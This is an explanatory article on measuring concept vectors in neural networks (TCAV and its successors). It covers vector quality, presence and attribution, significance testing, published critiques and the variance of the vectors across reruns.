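# Measuring concept vectors in neural networks: quality, presence and attribution

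## What a concept vector is and what is measured

A concept vector is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that represents something people can name, such as stripes, the size of a cell nucleus or flattery. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to describe in human terms what a trained network computes, use these vectors to look for a concept inside a network and to test whether it affects the network's decisions. They need a tool like this because a network's activations are not labelled. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the model's vector space, whose axes are pixels and activations, from a human vector space made up of concepts. A concept vector translates a human concept into the model's space. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2017 and at a conference in 2018, and most later methods build on it.

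Researchers measure three things about such a vector. Quality is how well the vector represents its concept. Presence is whether the concept appears in one input, how strongly, and where. Attribution is how much the concept influences the network's output, and in which direction. A good result on one does not guarantee a good result on another, and many disputes over concept vectors began when someone assumed it did.

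### Activations, directions and scores

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layer below. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. A layer with m units has m activations, which together define a point in a space with m axes. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of the field, calls this the latent space of the layer. It can be very large in image networks, where a layer produces a grid of values with a width, a height and a number of channels. Kim and colleagues flattened this grid into one list, so a layer with 14 by 14 positions and 1,024 channels gives a space with 200,704 axes.

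Each input lands at one point in this space. The working assumption behind concept vectors is that inputs which show a concept lie further along some direction than inputs which do not. To find the direction, a researcher collects a concept set (say, photographs of striped things) and a reference set (often random photographs), and records the activations for both. The simplest concept vector is then the difference of means:

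v = (mean activations of the concept set) − (mean activations of the reference set)

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several current methods. Kim and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart and used the vector perpendicular to its boundary, which they named a concept activation vector (CAV).

The dot product compares an input's activations with the concept vector by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the vector has length 1, the dot product is the input's projection, which is how far the input lies along the concept's direction. Subtracting a threshold from the projection gives the signed distance to a flat boundary, with the concept on the positive side. Cosine similarity divides the projection by the length of the activations, so it depends only on the angle between the activations and the vector. It ranges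 from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite).

Attribution brings in the other end of the network. A classifier finishes with one number per class, the class score or logit, before it converts these numbers into probabilities. All the layers above the chosen one amount to a function h that takes activations a and returns the score of one class. The gradient of h, written ∇h, lists how fast the score changes as each single activation rises. The directional derivative is the rate of change when all the activations move together along the concept vector:

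S = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

Kim and colleagues call S the conceptual sensitivity of the class to the concept for that input. When S is positive, a small push towards the concept raises the class score. Their TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which S is positive.

### Where the idea came from

Concept vectors draw on three lines of earlier work, one of which concerned words. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained simple networks that assign each word a list of numbers, or vector. Earlier work had found that the vector for "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" is closest to the vector for "Queen". Mikolov and colleagues built a test of nearly 20,000 such questions, choosing each answer by cosine distance and counting synonyms as errors. In one comparison, their better model correctly answered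 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. So a relation such as "superlative of" behaves roughly, but far from reliably, like a constant offset between word vectors, that is, a direction in the vector space.

A second line of work came from linear probes. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of a trained image network. They compared these probes to thermometers because they take a reading without influencing the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer they tested. They noted that one could also fit probes to other labels to find out whether a given part of a model contains information about any chosen factor. On handwritten digits, layers with random,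 untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a probe can succeed by using information that was already in the input rather than learned in training.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) looked for concepts in single units. It compared the image regions where each unit was most active (its top 0.5% of activations) with regions that people had labelled as lamp, wheel, grass and so on. A unit counted as a detector if the overlap exceeded 4% of the combined area. Randomly rotating the 256 axes of one layer reduced the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit by 80%, although a network that undoes the rotation in its next layer classifies exactly as before. Concepts therefore line up with single units more often than they would by chance. But *Network Dissection* found matches for only about a quarter of its concepts, according to *Artificial Neural Nets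 and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), which also objects that the overlap doesn't show whether removing a unit would affect the network. A single unit is a direction along one axis, so it is a special case of a concept vector, which can combine any number of units.

### A layer with two units

For example, in a layer with two units, the activations of any input are a pair (a1, a2). Suppose three concept examples have activations (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 0), and three reference examples have (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0). The mean of the concept set is (4, 1) and the mean of the reference set is (1, 1). The difference is (3, 0), and dividing it by its length gives the unit vector (1, 0).

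The vector's quality looks perfect on these six examples. The concept examples project to 3, 4 and 5 and the reference examples to 0, 1 and 2, so a threshold at 2.5, halfway between the two means, separates them without error. But the same examples produced the vector, so they are weak evidence of how well it separates new ones. Researchers therefore report accuracy on held-out examples.

A new input with activations (3.5, 2) projects to 3.5, which is above the threshold of 2.5, so the concept counts as present. Cosine similarity would rank the reference example (2, 0) above the concept example (4, 2). The reference example points exactly along the vector and has a cosine of 1, while the concept example has a cosine of 0.89. Cosine ignores a point's distance from the origin, which in this layer indicates whether the concept is present.

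Attribution measures how the class score changes along the concept vector. Suppose the class score is 2·a2. Its gradient is (0, 2), and the dot product with the concept vector (1, 0) is 0. The new input scores 4, and moving it one unit along the concept vector, to (4.5, 2), leaves the score at 4. Now suppose the score is 1.5·a1 + 2·a2. The gradient is (1.5, 2), the derivative along the concept vector is 1.5, and the same move raises the score from 9.25 to 10.75.

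The activations, the vector, its accuracy and the projection of the new input are the same under both scores. A network encodes a concept when an observer can read the concept from the activations, and it uses the concept when the output depends on it. With the score 2·a2, the network encodes the concept perfectly but does not use it, and no measurement of the activations alone would reveal that the concept is unused.

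The derivative can also be nonzero when the concept is absent. An input at (0, 2) projects to 0 on the concept vector, so the concept is absent, yet the derivative of the score 1.5·a1 + 2·a2 along that vector is still 1.5. The derivative measures the effect of adding a little of the concept, not how much of it the input already has. The gradient is the same everywhere in this example because the score is linear, but in a real network it changes from input to input, so the derivative for one photograph may not hold for another.

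The zero derivative also depends on the vector being right. A linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the two sets would return roughly (0.89, 0.45) from the same six points, because the positions of the outermost examples on the second unit tilt its boundary. That vector also separates the examples perfectly, but the derivative of 2·a2 along it is 0.89, so a researcher would report that the class depends on the concept. Variation that is unrelated to the concept but can change the computed vector is called a distractor. The concept in this example happens to lie along a single unit, but it need not. If all six points were rotated by 45 degrees, the difference of means would become (0.71, 0.71), spread over both units, and every projection onto it would stay the same.

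### Encoded and used in real networks

Schnoor and colleagues use the classifier's accuracy to measure whether a network encodes a concept, and the directional derivative to measure whether the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the same distinction one of their five principles for explaining networks, and point out that neuroscientists encountered it earlier. Experimenters can decode the category of an object a person sees from much of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise the object.

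The gap is easy to produce on purpose. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of other sentences from these networks with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on networks trained on ordinary mixed data reached about 80% to 83%. Most of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%, still above chance.

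One way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is to remove it and measure how the model's performance changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a Google language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to detect a grammatical property, deleted the direction it relied on, and repeated this with new classifiers until none did better than always guessing the most common label. Before deletion, a classifier could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for that baseline. Deleting this information left BERT's word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information, which a classifier could read with about 90% accuracy, cut word prediction accuracy to 12%.

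Much of the damage in the second figure comes from deleting so many directions, whatever they encode. Removing part of speech took out 585 directions, and removing 585 random directions already lowered word-prediction accuracy to 56%. The further 44-point drop is the evidence that BERT uses part of speech. The 94% baseline is also high because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, the baseline was 57% and the pattern held: removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by about one point, while removing part of speech lowered it to 6%. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe reads a property and how much the model needs it. Six properties is a small sample, though, and their result on phrase starts covers only the last layer. BERT may well use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so a claim that a model uses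 a property should specify the layer.

Newer language models show the same gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model gave the wrong answer, a probe on the final layer still found the right one 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is not Causality*, split the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B into many small components. They compared the components that a truth probe weighs most heavily with those to which the model's true-or-false answer is most sensitive, and only about 12% were on both lists. Removing 16 shared components flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that only the probe favoured and 1% for 16 random ones. This is a small preprint on one model and one task, but the three groups ranked in the same order on held-out data.

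Derivative and deletion tests can disagree. A derivative takes little compute, but it describes the effect of a tiny change at one point, so it can miss an effect that appears only after a large change. Deletion makes a large change, which may put the network into states that never occur in normal operation. Either test can be the better guide to faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, rather than how plausible people find it.

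### Nine cases

Nine cases from 2018 to 2026 put these measures to work. Most of them concern image classifiers, and the last two concern language models.

| Case | Mainly about | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes and zebras | Attribution | Does a push towards "stripes" raise the zebra score for most photographs of zebras? |
| Different example images | Quality, attribution | Does the verdict change when other images stand for the same concept? |
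| Cell nuclei in breast tissue | Quality, attribution | Can a vector stand for a quantity, with R² (the share of variation that a fitted line accounts for) in place of accuracy? |
| Planted marks | Quality | Does the vector point at the concept, or at something that tends to come with it? |
| Labelled birds | Presence | Does the measure find the concept in the right image and in the right spot? |
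| Random vectors | Attribution | Does a meaningful vector show more influence than a random one? |
| Layers and architectures | Quality, attribution | Does the answer hold in another layer, or in another network? |
| Five hundred concepts | Presence, attribution | Which vectors detect a concept in text, and which change the text under steering, when researchers add the vector to the activations as the model runs? |
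| Character traits | Presence | Does a projection track traits such as flattery in a model's behaviour? |

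## Stripes and zebras: the original 2018 test

An image classifier can confidently label a photograph "zebra" without anyone knowing whether it relies on the stripes, the horse-like shape or the grass in the background. Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, developed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) to answer such questions with a number. The usual tool at the time was the saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that matter most to the class score. A saliency map can highlight a zebra's flank, but it can't show whether stripes in general matter to the class, and there is no clear way to interpret a difference in brightness between two maps. TCAV was meant to let people with little expertise in machine learning test any concept they could illustrate, without retraining the network.

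### From striped pictures to a vector

The analyst begins by collecting a concept set. For stripes and other textures, Kim and colleagues took pictures from the labelled collection used in *Network Dissection*. They deliberately used only 30 to 500 pictures per concept, because a real user may not be able to gather many. A concept doesn't have to be something the network learned to label. ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train these networks, had no category for arms, so the researchers found 30 pictures of arms themselves. For colours, they generated 500 synthetic pictures with random values in the colour channels. The reference set was usually an equal number of randomly chosen photographs.

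The analyst then chooses a layer, runs both sets through the network up to that layer, and trains a linear classifier on the activations. The classifier learns one weight per unit, which together form a vector w, and an offset b. It labels a picture with activations a as striped when

w · a + b > 0

The boundary is the set of points where this sum is zero. If a and a′ both lie on the boundary, subtracting one equation from the other gives w · (a − a′) = 0, so w is perpendicular to every line within the boundary. It also points towards the striped side, because moving along w raises the sum. The CAV is this vector w, which is called the normal to the boundary.

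The procedure returns a vector whether or not the network represents the concept. In a layer with 200,704 activations, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of a few hundred pictures without error, including two groups of random photographs. Perfect accuracy on the training pictures is therefore very weak evidence that the network represents the concept, and the vector needs other checks.

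### The score and its price

For the zebra class, the TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive conceptual sensitivity S. If S is positive for 49 of 50 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.98. A TCAV score near 1 means that a small push towards stripes raises the zebra score for almost all the photographs. A TCAV score near 0 usually means that the push lowers the zebra score for almost all of them, and one near 0.5 means that the push has no consistent effect.

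In the 2017 preprint, Kim and colleagues instead added the entire CAV to the activations, ran the remaining layers, and counted the photographs whose zebra probability went up. They admitted that this was somewhat ad hoc, since the length of the vector can depend on how the classifier was trained. The conference version uses a derivative, which needs no step size. Counting signs removes the remaining dependence on length, because doubling the vector doubles every S without changing its sign.

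However, the score does not reflect the size of the effect. Suppose four photographs have sensitivities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −2. The TCAV score is 0.75, which suggests that the concept helps the class, although the average sensitivity is about −0.4. Kim and colleagues noted that a measure could account for magnitude, but they reported the fraction of positive sensitivities.

This loss appears in the zebra test itself. Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for an open-source library, runs a version of the test on 50 zebra photographs with 120 striped pictures. Across three neighbouring layers and two random reference sets, the share of positive sensitivities was always between 0.98 and 1.00. The average sensitivity ranged from 1.08 to 2.20, and both extremes came from the same layer, with only the random photographs changed.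 An analyst who saw only the count would miss this difference.

Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no vote with a graded one, Φ(αS). Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and α sets how steep the rise is. With α = 1, the four sensitivities above give votes of 0.54, 0.54, 0.54 and 0.02, which average 0.41, so the concept no longer appears to help. As α grows, the graded score approaches the original one. The researchers also point out that the original count treats zero like a negative value. In the earlier two-unit example, with class score 2·a2 and concept vector (1, 0), every sensitivity is exactly zero, so the TCAV score is 0 rather than 0.5. A reader would take that to mean the concept strongly lowers the class score, when it has no effect.

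### Testing against chance

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, so Kim and colleagues needed a way to discard meaningless CAVs. In their preprint, a CAV for lace-like textures had a high score for zebras, and CAVs trained on one random set against another often scored fairly high too. They pointed out that some directions in a layer align closely with "zebra", and that a randomly chosen direction will usually overlap with them a little.

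The conference version repeats the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs as the reference set each time. This produces 500 TCAV scores for the same concept, class and layer. A two-sided t-test then checks whether their mean differs from 0.5:

t = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √500)

A large t, positive or negative, makes it unlikely that the true mean is 0.5. Kim and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which limits false positives by dividing the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They divided by two, which lowers a threshold of 0.05 to 0.025, and reported only CAVs that passed.

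The baseline is 0.5 because swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV and changes the sign of every sensitivity. A score of 0.8 becomes 0.2, so random vectors score 0.5 when averaged over both orders. Researchers now often measure the baseline instead of assuming it. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a common practice of training one group of CAVs on the concept set against various random sets and a second group on pairs of random sets. Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances, then compares the two groups' mean scores. The random mean is often very close to 0.5.

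A concept can pass the test even if its effect is small. If the 500 scores average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.2, t is 5.6, well past the usual thresholds, yet moving towards the concept lowers the class score for almost half of the photographs. Dividing the significance threshold by two is also lenient for a study that covers many concepts and layers. Seven concepts in ten layers make 70 tests, and at a threshold of 0.025 one or two would pass by chance.

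A less obvious weakness is that the 500 runs are not independent, because they all use the same concept set. If the CAV is a difference of means, each run subtracts a new random mean from the same concept mean. With sets of equal size and similar spread, half of the variation in sensitivity comes from the concept pictures. That half is common to every run, so averaging over more runs can't reduce it. An arbitrary batch of photographs used as the "concept" could therefore produce 500 consistent scores and pass. The test checks whether the result survives a change of random photographs, but not whether it would survive a change of striped ones. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) studies how much the vector and the score vary between reruns.

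### Relative concept vectors

Related concepts often have similar CAVs. Vectors for brown hair and black hair both contain whatever distinguishes hair from random photographs, so their scores are hard to compare. For a relative CAV, the analyst trains the classifier on pictures of one concept against a reference set of pictures of another. The projection of a new picture onto the resulting vector indicates which of the two concepts it resembles more. With three textures, the reference set for stripes can be the dotted and meshed pictures combined.

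A layer with two units illustrates the change. Suppose the mean activations are (4, 3) for striped pictures, (1, 3) for dotted pictures and (1, 0) for random photographs, so the second unit responds to any texture. With differences of means, stripes against random gives (3, 3) and dots against random gives (0, 3), and the cosine between these vectors is 0.71. Stripes against dots gives (3, 0), because the shared texture component cancels out. Now let the class score be 2·a2, where a2 is the second unit's activation, so the score depends on texture of any kind. The derivative is positive along both vectors that use random photographs, so an analyst would conclude that both stripes and dots matter. The derivative is 0 along the relative vector, stripes against dots.

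The relative vector measures only whether stripes matter more than dots. A zero can mean that neither concept matters or that both matter equally, so a relative score can't replace an ordinary one. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including the zebra test, which compares textures with one another.

### Checking the vector itself

Kim and colleagues measured quality by the classifier's accuracy on held-out pictures, with a test set a third the size of the training set. They did this in many layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. The concept classifiers had to tell related concepts apart, such as stripes from zigzags and dots, which is harder than telling stripes from random photographs. Accuracy was high throughout the network for colours, and rose in the higher layers for objects and people. This fits the usual view that image networks detect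 simple patterns first and combine them into objects later.

Held-out accuracy is good evidence that a concept is encoded, but it doesn't establish that the CAV points only at the concept. The direction that best separates two sets can differ from the direction of the concept, as *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) argues, and Kim and colleagues themselves said that accuracy alone did not show the vectors to be meaningful to people. They therefore visualised the vectors with DeepDream, which starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to increase its activation along a chosen direction. Vectors for knitted textures and corgis produced recognisable knitting and corgi faces. The colour vectors also produced random textures, and the zebra vectors produced patterns that suggested water, trees and grass. The researchers thought the network had probably learned to associate zebras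 with the backgrounds in its training photographs. The background could also have entered through the concept set, because the CAV came from pictures of zebras in those same surroundings.

To measure how strongly a concept was present in a picture, the researchers sorted pictures by the cosine similarity between their activations and the concept activation vector (CAV). The corgi photographs closest to "striped" contained striped things, such as a striped tube or vertical blinds behind the dog. The striped pictures closest to "CEO" were pinstripes, and the neckties closest to "model women" were worn by women. The corgi photographs least similar to "striped" had checked or knitted patterns, probably because the researchers had trained that vector against checked and knitted textures. Which pictures rank as least striped therefore depends on the reference set.

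Sorting is the weakest of the three measurements in the paper. Kim and colleagues showed the few highest- and lowest-ranked pictures for each concept and judged by eye whether they fitted it. They did not report a rate of correct detections or set a threshold above which a concept counts as present. They recommended sorting as a way to check whether the example pictures had produced a sensible vector, and it is useful for that.

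### Findings in two image classifiers

Kim and colleagues ran the attribution test on GoogLeNet and its successor, Inception V3. Many results matched common sense. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dog sleds. The results also depended on the layer. Stripes influenced the zebra score in earlier layers, while a concept for race influenced the "ping-pong ball" class most strongly close to the output.

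The ping-pong result is one of several findings about people. Neither network had been trained to recognise race or gender, but the TCAV scores agreed with earlier work suggesting that the ping-pong ball class was linked to a particular race. The concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons. The preprint reports that "baby" mattered for school buses, since some of the photographs include children, and that "red" mattered for cucumbers, which the researchers attributed to the tomatoes and carrots that often lie next to them. For dumbbells, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested, even though only 30 pictures defined it. An earlier DeepDream image of a dumbbell had also shown an arm attached.

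The significance test removed some results. In an early layer called mixed4a, the concept "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras in some runs. The score wasn't consistent across retrainings, so the researchers discarded it as spurious.

These findings made the method popular, but they are weak evidence that it is accurate. Nobody knows what GoogLeNet depends on when it labels a zebra, so the findings can only be judged by whether they match intuition. A method that reported plausible associations from the training photographs would match intuition just as well, whether or not the network used those associations. The researchers found plausible explanations for the surprising results afterwards, by looking at the photographs.

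### The caption experiment

To check their results against more than intuition, Kim and colleagues built a test case in which they could estimate the right answer. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each image, such as the word "cab" at the bottom of a photograph of a cab. The noise level p was the probability that a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the correct caption. They trained four networks, each with a different noise level. A network could learn to classify from the picture, the caption or both, but noisier captions were less useful.

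They then tested each network on photographs without captions to get an approximate ground truth. High accuracy meant the network could rely on the picture, and a collapse in accuracy meant it had needed the caption. For TCAV, they trained an image CAV on photographs of each class and a caption CAV on pictures with the caption intact and all other pixels randomly shuffled.

The TCAV scores agreed with the networks' accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, accuracy stayed high, and the image concept had a higher TCAV score than the caption concept in all four networks. For cucumbers, accuracy fell, and the caption concept sometimes scored higher. This agreement is the best evidence in the paper, because removing the captions tests the networks' behaviour without any concept vector.

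Accuracy on photographs without captions is only an approximate measure of which concept a network relies on. If a network was trained entirely on captioned photographs, part of a drop in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar input. High accuracy without captions shows that the picture is enough for the network, but the network might still use the caption when there is one. The experiment also checks only which of two concepts matters more, not whether the difference between scores of 0.7 and 0.9 means anything, and three classes with one kind of added cue are a small sample. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) later introduced a stricter comparison, using scenes with and without an added object such as a dog. It compares the TCAV score for "dog" between two models, one trained to classify the objects and the other the scenes. The dog should matter more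 to the model that classifies objects, so the expected order follows from the training labels.

Kim and colleagues also used the caption networks to test saliency maps. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and used the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise. Each person did six tasks for a single network, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, the person saw four images with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network on ten-point scales. They also rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

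People identified the right concept from the maps 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or picked the wrong one. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right concept, the other kind did not.

The result is strong evidence that saliency maps are hard to read, at least for untrained viewers and for this question. It isn't a direct comparison with TCAV, because participants saw no TCAV scores. The researchers compared those scores with the ground truth themselves. A fair comparison would show both kinds of explanation to the same people.

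### Diabetic retinopathy

The last application was to a network that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. Grades ran from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (the most severe form). Doctors grade by looking for signs that differ from level to level. Tiny bulges in the blood vessels, called microaneurysms, can appear early, while scars from laser treatment are associated with advanced disease. Kim and colleagues used these signs as the concepts and discussed the scores with a medical expert.

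At level 4, signs that doctors use for diagnosis had high TCAV scores, and signs they don't use had low ones. But at level 1, a type of aneurysm abbreviated HMA scored fairly high, although doctors treat it as a sign of a more severe level. The network also tended to grade level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight at level 1.

This divergence is more informative than another confirmation of common sense because it coincides with an error that the researchers could count independently. The high score would explain the error if HMA pushed the network towards a higher grade. But the score for level 1 measures whether a push towards HMA raises the level 1 output, and it is not obvious that a network that uses HMA to raise grades to level 2 would show this effect. The link between the score and the error is therefore only suggestive. Establishing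 it would require an intervention, such as deleting the HMA direction from the activations and counting the grading errors again.

### Networks with a known answer

Other researchers soon tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check exactly. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) used a network that classified images of a single red or green bar as horizontal or vertical. Changing only the bar's colour gives the true effect of colour on the output. When colour and orientation were unrelated in the data, the true effect was zero and TCAV gave colour no importance. When most bars of one orientation had the same colour, the true effect was still zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0, the maximum.

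*Best of both worlds* (2021) reports that TCAV fails on the same kind of images even when colour and orientation are unrelated. A small network classified the orientation of the bars with 100% accuracy on test images without relying on their colour. Its activations still encoded colour, and the original test found colour significant in two of three layers. The sensitivities for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but the TCAV score ignores that difference because it counts only their signs. The two papers disagree about TCAV in this case, but both results are plausible because a count of signs can come out either way when the sensitivities are tiny.

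The significance test, which was supposed to catch such errors, also performed badly. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) looked for false positives in GoogLeNet by testing concepts on classes that seemed unrelated to them, such as textures on great white sharks and colours on aprons. The original t-test found a significant effect in every layer they examined, a false positive rate of 100%. The choice of controls involves some guesswork, since colour might be relevant to aprons, but a test that never returns a negative result can't distinguish one concept from another.

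Pfau and colleagues use a permutation test instead of the t-test. They shuffle the labels of the example pictures, train a CAV on the shuffled labels, and repeat this up to 500 times to see what scores meaningless vectors produce. The p-value is the share of these vectors whose score is at least as extreme as the real CAV's. Each meaningless vector comes from its own random grouping of the pictures, so the test captures variation that 500 runs with one fixed concept set leave out. They found that the t-test underestimates this variation.

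They also replaced the derivative as the measure of sensitivity. They scaled the CAV to unit length, moved the activations a fixed distance along it, and recorded the change in the class probability. The 2017 preprint had done much the same without the scaling. With both changes, the false positive rate fell to 0% after correction for multiple tests. On its own, the permutation test reduced false positives more than the new measure did. For sharks, before correction, the permutation test with the original measure lowered the rate from 100% to 60%, while the new measure with the t-test lowered it only to 93%. Using both changes lowered it to 13%.

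The fixed step also did better on individual images. Pfau and colleagues trained a network on slides of lymph node tissue in which they had raised the contrast of the cancerous samples. They then changed the contrast of each test image slightly and measured how much the prediction moved. Their method ranked pairs of images by this sensitivity correctly 92% of the time, compared with 45% for the original derivative, which is no better than guessing. This is a harder task than the one Kim and colleagues designed their score for, which was to describe whole classes. Still, a positive derivative for one photograph is a poor guide to what the network does with that photograph.

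Pfau and colleagues also repeated the zebra test on GoogLeNet. The original t-test found every concept significant in every layer, while the permutation test found significant results in only some layers. They had no ground truth for this network and left open whether it uses zigzags to recognise a zebra.

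## The same test with different example images

Anyone who repeats the zebra test has to choose new pictures of striped things and new random photographs to contrast them with. Different pictures give a different concept vector and sometimes a different conclusion. If the TCAV score were 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, an analyst would conclude first that stripes help the zebra class and then that they make no difference, although the network hasn't changed. To deal with this, Kim and colleagues ran the test many times and averaged the scores. They gave no rule for how many photographs or runs are enough, and it was unclear whether the average converges to the right score.

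### How fast the vector settles

In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau analyse what happens when the analyst keeps the striped pictures and draws N new random photographs for each run. The simplest case is the difference of means. The mean of the striped pictures stays the same, so the vector changes only because the mean of the random photographs changes. To measure the change, they take the variance of each entry of the vector across runs and add these up over all units. For a difference of means, the result is

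Var(v) = (total variance of the random photographs' activations) / N

This is the ordinary rule for averages. Each photograph's activations differ from the true mean, and these differences cancel more as more photographs are averaged. Suppose the random photographs' activations in a two-unit layer have a variance of 4 on one unit and 2 on the other. The variance of the vector is then 0.6 with 10 photographs per run and 0.06 with 100. The vector's typical error is the square root of its variance, so it falls more slowly, from about 0.77 to 0.24.

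A trained classifier has no such simple formula, because each weight depends on all the pictures at once. Wenkmann and Garreau studied logistic regression, a linear classifier that estimates the probability that a picture shows the concept. They let the number of random photographs grow while the striped set stayed the same size, since labelled pictures of a concept are scarce and random photographs are cheap. If v_N is the vector computed with N random photographs and v_∞ is the vector it approaches, they proved that

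√N · (v_N − v_∞) → a bell curve with a fixed spread

The gap between the two vectors therefore shrinks like 1/√N, and its variance like 1/N. The proof rewrites the gap as an average over the random photographs, and the distribution of such an average approaches a bell curve. Each photograph's weight in the average grows exponentially with its dot product with the vector, so the random photographs that most resemble the concept have the most influence.

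The proof needs four assumptions. The random photographs must surround the mean of the concept set, meaning that some minimum share of them lies beyond it in every direction. Extreme activations must be rare, as they are when activations are bounded. The classifier's offset must fall in step with the shrinking share of striped pictures as the reference set grows. Finally, the vector must approach a single limit. Wenkmann and Garreau call this assumption the central one. It is also a strong one, because it leaves only the speed of convergence to prove.

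The theorem also describes the limit as the number of photographs grows. A layer of an image network can have hundreds of thousands of units, and a few hundred photographs can't surround a point in a space with that many dimensions, because there are always directions in which none of them lie. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the 1/N rule holds for reference sets of ordinary size.

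### Stripes, zigzags and dots in ResNet-50

Wenkmann and Garreau ran their main experiment on ResNet-50 with the concepts striped, zigzagged and dotted. For values of N from 10 to 300, they drew N random photographs from a pool of 1,000 and computed a vector. They did this 50 times to obtain a variance, then repeated the procedure ten times for each N. They also tested a version of BERT that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, using hand-picked lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts.

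They fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to each set of results. If the variance were exactly proportional to 1/N, b would be zero, and the variance with 300 examples would be 3% of the variance with 10. The table shows values calculated from the fitted curves for one layer of each network. Its last two columns give the standard deviation of the TCAV score between runs. The support vector machine is the linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the two sets of examples, and the original TCAV software uses a version of it by default.

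| Network | Method | Vector variance left at N = 300 | Spread of score, N = 10 | Spread of score, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Difference of means | 5% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50 | Logistic regression | 14% | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50 | Support vector machine | 63% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| BERT | Difference of means | 3% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| BERT | Logistic regression | 21% | 0.24 | 0.15 |
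| BERT | Support vector machine | 51% | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Only the difference of means comes close to the 1/N rule over this range. Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance declines approximately as 1/N for every method. This describes the part that shrinks fairly well, but for the support vector machine more than half of the variance remains. One possible cause is the training procedure, which approximates the best boundary in many small random steps and can return different vectors for the same images. For logistic regression, though, they found that the random starting point made little difference, at least on a small network.

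That small network predicted from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and its concepts were "male" and "female". The researchers also tested a small language model called SmolLM2 and two models that combine images with text, CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. CLIP has no zebra class, so they measured how well a zebra photograph matched the caption "a photo of a zebra". In every case, the variance of the vector fell as N grew. The size of the variance also depended on the layer, the scaling of the activations and the settings of the classifier, so a number of photographs that is enough for one layer may be too few for another.

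### FastCAV

The difference of means also takes much less computation than training a classifier. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a vector that needs no training. The method averages the activations of all pictures, striped and random together, subtracts this overall mean from the mean of the striped pictures, and scales the result to length 1. In the two-unit layer from the first section, the concept mean was (4, 1) and the reference mean was (1, 1). The overall mean is (2.5, 1), the difference is (1.5, 0), and the scaled vector is (1, 0), as before. The two methods always give the same direction because the overall mean lies on the straight line between the two group means. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) showed that FastCAV is the difference of means multiplied by a constant.

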